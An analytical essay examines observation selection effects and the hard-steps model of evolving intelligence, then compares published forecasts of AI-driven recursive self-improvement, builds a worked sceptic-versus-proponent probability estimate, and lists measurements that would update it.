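Some philosophers and engineers have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine the weak point in this argument. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the observation was guaranteed because there would otherwise be no observer.

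How much we can infer from our existence about how hard intelligence is to evolve depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all observers. If only beings with human-level intelligence count as observers, every observer comes from a planet where such intelligence evolved, so our existence isn't evidence either way. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. Intelligence is then almost certainly not so hard to evolve, because there would be vastly more beings like us if it evolved easily.

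The second principle supports the view that intelligence is easy to reach, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts the principle should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that this view is right, even if all the other evidence made the opposite a trillion trillion times as likely. Few people would want to settle the feasibility of AI in this way. Evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee we would see is more informative.

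Shulman and Bostrom use other animals to judge how likely intelligence was to evolve. We could only be here if every necessary step occurred among our ancestors, but those steps needn't have occurred anywhere else. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses still evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use, and crows and elephants became clever separately too. The path from the first nervous systems to a fairly intelligent animal therefore can't have been extremely improbable, unless the shared ancestor already had some rare and hidden advantage.

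No other surviving animal has reached the human level, so this evidence covers intelligence only up to that level, while Kruel's argument concerns the levels above it. There may also be no series of small changes that could turn an octopus's brain into something like ours.

### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared fairly late in the period during which the Earth can support life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to have appeared earlier. It would be a strange coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it evolved in time.

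On this view, evolution had to pass one or more "hard steps", which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as "against the odds within the allowed time". Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the timing of such steps with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. People have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error. One lock takes ten hours on average and another takes a hundred. Among the few people who open every lock within the hour, these two take about equally long, because anyone who was slow at either ran out of time. The time a hard step took on Earth is therefore almost no evidence of how hard it was.

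The time it took humans to evolve from a chimpanzee-like ancestor is some evidence about whether that step was hard. The Earth will stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion years. Suppose the ancestor was in place six million years ago and the step from there to humans was hard. On planets where the step succeeded, it would be about equally likely to happen at any time in the remaining habitable period, so the chance that it would happen within the first six million years is only about 0.5%. Yudkowsky concludes that the path from chimpanzee-like intelligence to ours was easy. Shulman and Bostrom are more cautious and conclude that there was at most one hard step in this period.

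Their caution is reasonable because the calculation assumes that the step could begin only with a chimpanzee-like ancestor. Carter's first list of hard steps had only two, one of which was a final breakthrough in the development of the brain. A step can also depend on luck without being hard in Carter's sense. A step that takes 100 million years on average has only about a 6% chance of happening within six million years.

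*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether there were any hard steps. It examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason for thinking these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give other possible explanations. Earlier examples may have died out without leaving recognizable fossils, or the first species to succeed may have taken all the available space or destroyed the conditions that others needed.

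Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, and our species may have driven them to extinction. If the first intelligent species would always have wiped out a second, the absence of a second one today is weak evidence that intelligence is unlikely to evolve. It is equally weak evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that rivals would have caught up if the returns to intelligence were diminishing. Neanderthals are not a fully independent case, though, because they inherited a large brain from an ancestor they shared with us.

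Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by the slow development of the planet. Animals need oxygen, for example, which took billions of years to build up in the air. Humans may have appeared fairly soon after the Earth became suitable for them. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

Even a hard step for evolution may be easy for engineers. Evolution has very rarely produced a freely rotating wheel, because a partly formed wheel is useless to an animal, but a person can design a whole wheel before making it. Most of the candidate hard steps, such as the evolution of cells and photosynthesis, are also irrelevant to AI.

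### What a single case can support

Human evolution shows that a blind search can get from an ape's intelligence to ours, and that doing so doesn't have to take a hundred times as much hardware. We can't infer from this one case how often such a search succeeds, because nobody knows how many planets or species failed.

The divergence is even weaker evidence about how far intelligence can extend beyond ours. Kruel was right that a gap below us doesn't prove that there is a similar gap above. But the human brain seems unlikely to be the natural upper limit, because it has to pass through a birth canal and run on the food that one body can find, and neither constraint applies to a data center. Better minds than ours are therefore probably possible, but this doesn't show how much better they can be or how hard they are to find.

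AI may eventually provide a second independent case of human-level general intelligence. Today's language models don't count because they learned from human writing. A system that reached general human ability without human data, much as AlphaZero mastered chess and other board games, would be far better evidence that this ability is easy to reach.

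## Making an overall estimate and keeping it up to date

Published probabilities for some form of recursive self-improvement range from 8% to 60%. Much of that spread comes from forecasters answering different questions.

### What the published numbers measure

In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. Effective compute combines growth in training compute with growth in algorithmic efficiency. If a company uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much to get the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

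*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) instead estimated the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. Clark co-founded Anthropic but relied mainly on public evidence.

| Source | Claim | Method | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years before 2029 | Median of 8 experts | 20% |
| METR, August 2025 | The same | Median of 10 superforecasters | 8% |
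| METR, August 2025 | The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects of a month | Medians of both groups | 20.5% and 18% |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor by the end of 2027 | Personal judgement | 30% |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028 | Personal judgement | 60% |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Progress accelerates by itself with fixed chips and staff, at no stated date | Share of 200,000 simulations | 49% |

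Clark's claim is about whether a system could build its successor, even if it did so slowly or at great expense. METR's question requires progress to triple in speed, but any cause counts, including a surge in chip purchases (which both groups thought unlikely). The last period that counts is 2027 and 2028, so an acceleration that began in 2028 would come too late to qualify. Tadepalli's 49% is a share of simulations rather than a probability.

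The estimates are therefore more compatible than they look. Suppose someone accepts Clark's 60%, then assigns a 60% chance that each gain leads to a larger one and a 40% chance that a chip shortage doesn't get in the way. The product is about 14%, which lies between the estimates from METR's two groups.

METR's conditional question shows that the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would succeed at month-long projects. When both groups assumed that it would, the experts' median forecast hardly changed, while the superforecasters' more than doubled, bringing the two close together.

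Clark's main reason for the 60% is that AI advances mostly through patient engineering, which AI systems can already largely do. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Clark gives only 30% for 2027 because some research needs unconventional ideas, and AI has not yet supplied any that transformed the field. Clark is clearer than most forecasters about what would prove the forecast wrong. If no such system exists by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that current methods have "some fundamental deficiency".

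Other recent work suggests whether to raise or lower the estimate but gives no comparable number. Chan and colleagues argued in September 2026, without giving a probability, that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years and that this could trigger an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds researchers divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

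### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less.

Some of the forecasting errors were very large. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. In November 2026, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list.

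Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of having an automated AI researcher in March 2028. If the same ratio applies to longer forecasts, it would arrive between March 2028 and about January 2033.

Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were about right on two of five AI tests, including FrontierMath (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved), and fairly close on two others. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

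People were overconfident as well as slow. When Carlini asked for ranges with a 90% chance of containing the right answer, people gave such narrow ones that, on one question, no possible answer fell within more than half of them. A forecaster who moves the central date earlier without widening the range around it would still be overconfident.

This record is a good reason to expect AI to gain research skills sooner than most forecasts imply. It is much weaker evidence that those skills will make progress accelerate by itself, because a high test score doesn't change how quickly ideas run out or how many chips an experiment needs. Many forecasters have also begun to correct themselves, and Todd's later predictions were more accurate, so correcting recent forecasts further could overshoot.

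### A worked estimate

In this illustrative estimate, a sceptic and a proponent consider the claim that by the end of 2030, AI progress at some company will have accelerated for at least a year, and would have done so even without more people or chips. Both give a probability for each of the seven assumptions, supposing that the earlier ones hold.

The first assumption is that AI can do nearly all AI research by the end of 2029. The sceptic gives it a 50% chance, because agents still lack judgement and companies have probably handed them the easiest tasks first. The proponent gives it an 85% chance, because the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads grew very quickly in 2026 and forecasters have usually expected slower progress than occurred.

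The sceptic puts the chance that each gain leads to a larger one at 45%, because the best data, from computer chess, suggest a return to research of 0.8. The proponent points to Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which Tadepalli lists as 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. If these ranges are 90% intervals of bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a return above 1 is about 75% for vision and 97% for language models. But Chan and colleagues warn that such estimates may count gains from growing compute as gains from software, so the proponent settles on 80%.

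If AI does nearly all of the research, the remaining human work is less likely to hold it back. The proponent therefore estimates a 95% chance that the necessary parts improve together. The sceptic estimates 75%, because nobody has measured how well agents perform on the longest projects.

The two disagree most about whether research can speed up on the same chips. The sceptic gives this a 25% chance, because useful experiments may have to grow with the largest models. The proponent gives it 70%, because millions of AI researchers could learn to predict large training runs from small ones.

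The length of a round matters less for this claim, which requires only a year of acceleration. In a calculation by Chan and colleagues that ignores bottlenecks, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress would then be more than twice as fast after 11 months and ten times as fast after about 17. The proponent puts the probability that rounds are short enough at 90%. The sceptic expects training and testing to take longer and puts it at 75%.

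The sceptic gives an 80% chance that money and permission will be available, because investors could lose confidence or the law could impose a waiting period. The proponent gives 90%, based on rapid revenue growth and competition. Both think it likely (90% and 95%) that no necessary step depends on rare luck, because a year of acceleration doesn't require a higher level of intelligence.

The last two columns show each person's total if they adopt the other's figure for that one assumption.

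| Assumption | Sceptic | Proponent | Sceptic's new total | Proponent's new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all the research | 50% | 85% | 3.9% | 20% |
| Each gain leads to a larger one | 45% | 80% | 4.1% | 20% |
| The necessary parts improve together | 75% | 95% | 2.9% | 27% |
| Research speeds up on the same chips | 25% | 70% | 6.4% | 12% |
| Rounds are short enough | 75% | 90% | 2.7% | 29% |
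| Somebody pays and may go on | 80% | 90% | 2.6% | 31% |
| No step depends on rare luck | 90% | 95% | 2.4% | 33% |
| **All seven, with nothing changed** | **2.3%** | **35%** | | |

The proponent's total is 15 times the sceptic's, although only their figures for chips differ by more than a factor of two. The chip assumption also matters most, since the sceptic's total would nearly triple if the sceptic adopted the proponent's figure for chips and changed nothing else.

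The exact claim being estimated affects the total as much as the inputs do. If growth in chips were allowed to contribute, the sceptic and the proponent might both give 95% to the assumption about compute, which would raise the sceptic's total to 9% and the proponent's to 47%. If the deadline were the end of 2028, the proponent might lower both the first assumption and the one about rounds to 60%, which gives a total of 16%. The sceptic might lower them to 20% and 30%, which gives 0.4%.

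Someone who finds both people equally convincing should average their totals, which gives 19%. Averaging their probabilities for each assumption and multiplying the results gives only 11%, because this method treats the disagreements as unrelated. If the proponent is right about one assumption, they are probably more likely to be right about the others.

### The measurements that would change it most

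Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish. Four kinds would be especially useful here. The thresholds in the table are rough and come from the calculations in this and earlier sections.

| Measurement | Evidence for | Evidence against | Who could publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies, for small and large models | Tenfold a year while research effort triples | Threefold a year while research effort grows fourfold, or gains only in the largest runs | AI companies; Epoch AI can estimate it from outside |
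| Research spending on people, data, experiments and AI labor | AI labor passes half of spending, and efficiency grows at least as fast as research effort | AI labor stays below a tenth, or research effort grows much faster than efficiency | AI companies, including Anthropic in its reports to shareholders |
| Research productivity gained from each new model | More than 15% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and rising | Less than 5% per point, or falling | AI companies, or outside evaluators with access, such as METR |
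| Trials that vary AI labor and compute | With the same chips, 100 times the agents achieve about twice as much as 10 times the agents | The two groups achieve about the same | AI companies; METR or universities on a smaller scale |

Efficiency growth should come first because many other estimates depend on it. Companies would need to report the training compute of their models since 2024, which outsiders can only guess, and test their methods at several sizes. Tadepalli's model also requires the rate at which finished AI models become cheaper to run.

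The division of spending matters because the growth rate of research effort is the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by the company's spending on each. Suppose staff grows 2.5-fold a year, experimental compute 3.3-fold and AI labor 100-fold. If these make up 30%, 65% and 5% of spending, research effort grows 3.6-fold a year. If they make up 25%, 55% and 20%, it grows 6.1-fold. If efficiency triples every year, the estimated return to research is 0.86 in the first case and 0.61 in the second.

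A large share for AI labor also has an opposite effect, because better models help a company more if it relies on them more. In one formula from Cunningham and colleagues, one more point of capability raises research effort by the share of spending on AI labor times a factor γ, which they put at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Reaching the 15% threshold would then require AI labor to make up at least half of research spending if γ is 0.3, and practically all of it if γ is 0.15. The values of γ come from a 2023 study of older models, so this is only a rough guide.

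A 15% gain in productivity from one new model is hard to detect in a small trial. It would be easier to compare models five releases apart, since five successive gains of 15% roughly double productivity. A company could give a new model to randomly chosen teams some weeks before the others and count the improvements each team adds to the next model. Counting code or completed tasks instead would miss delays caused by a shortage of chips.

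The trials of labor and compute would test the assumption that matters most in the worked estimate. If labor and compute can replace each other fairly well (a σ of 1, with compute making up two thirds of the cost), research effort rises 2.2-fold with 10 times the labor and 4.6-fold with 100 times. If σ is 0.5, it rises 1.4-fold and 1.5-fold. A trial with only 10 times the labor could easily fail to distinguish the two cases, so the trials need the larger group of agents.

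Companies have little reason to publish results that would help competitors or alarm regulators. Chan and colleagues note that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. They suggest requiring companies to send standard reports to governments and independent auditors, who could check the figures without making every detail public.

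A new result should change the estimate only to the extent that it was more likely under one view than under the other. METR's participants thought they would learn little from AI beating people at a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected it. A good trial of labor and compute would be much more informative. Suppose it shows a large gain from extra agents, and that this result is four times as likely if research can speed up on the same chips as if it can't. The sceptic's odds on that assumption would rise from 1:3 to 4:3, or from 25% to 57%, and the sceptic's overall estimate would rise from 2.3% to 5.2%. The proponent's probability for the assumption would rise from 70% to 90%, and the proponent's overall estimate from 35% to 45%. If the trial instead gave equally strong evidence against the assumption, the overall estimates would fall to 0.7% for the sceptic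 and 18% for the proponent.
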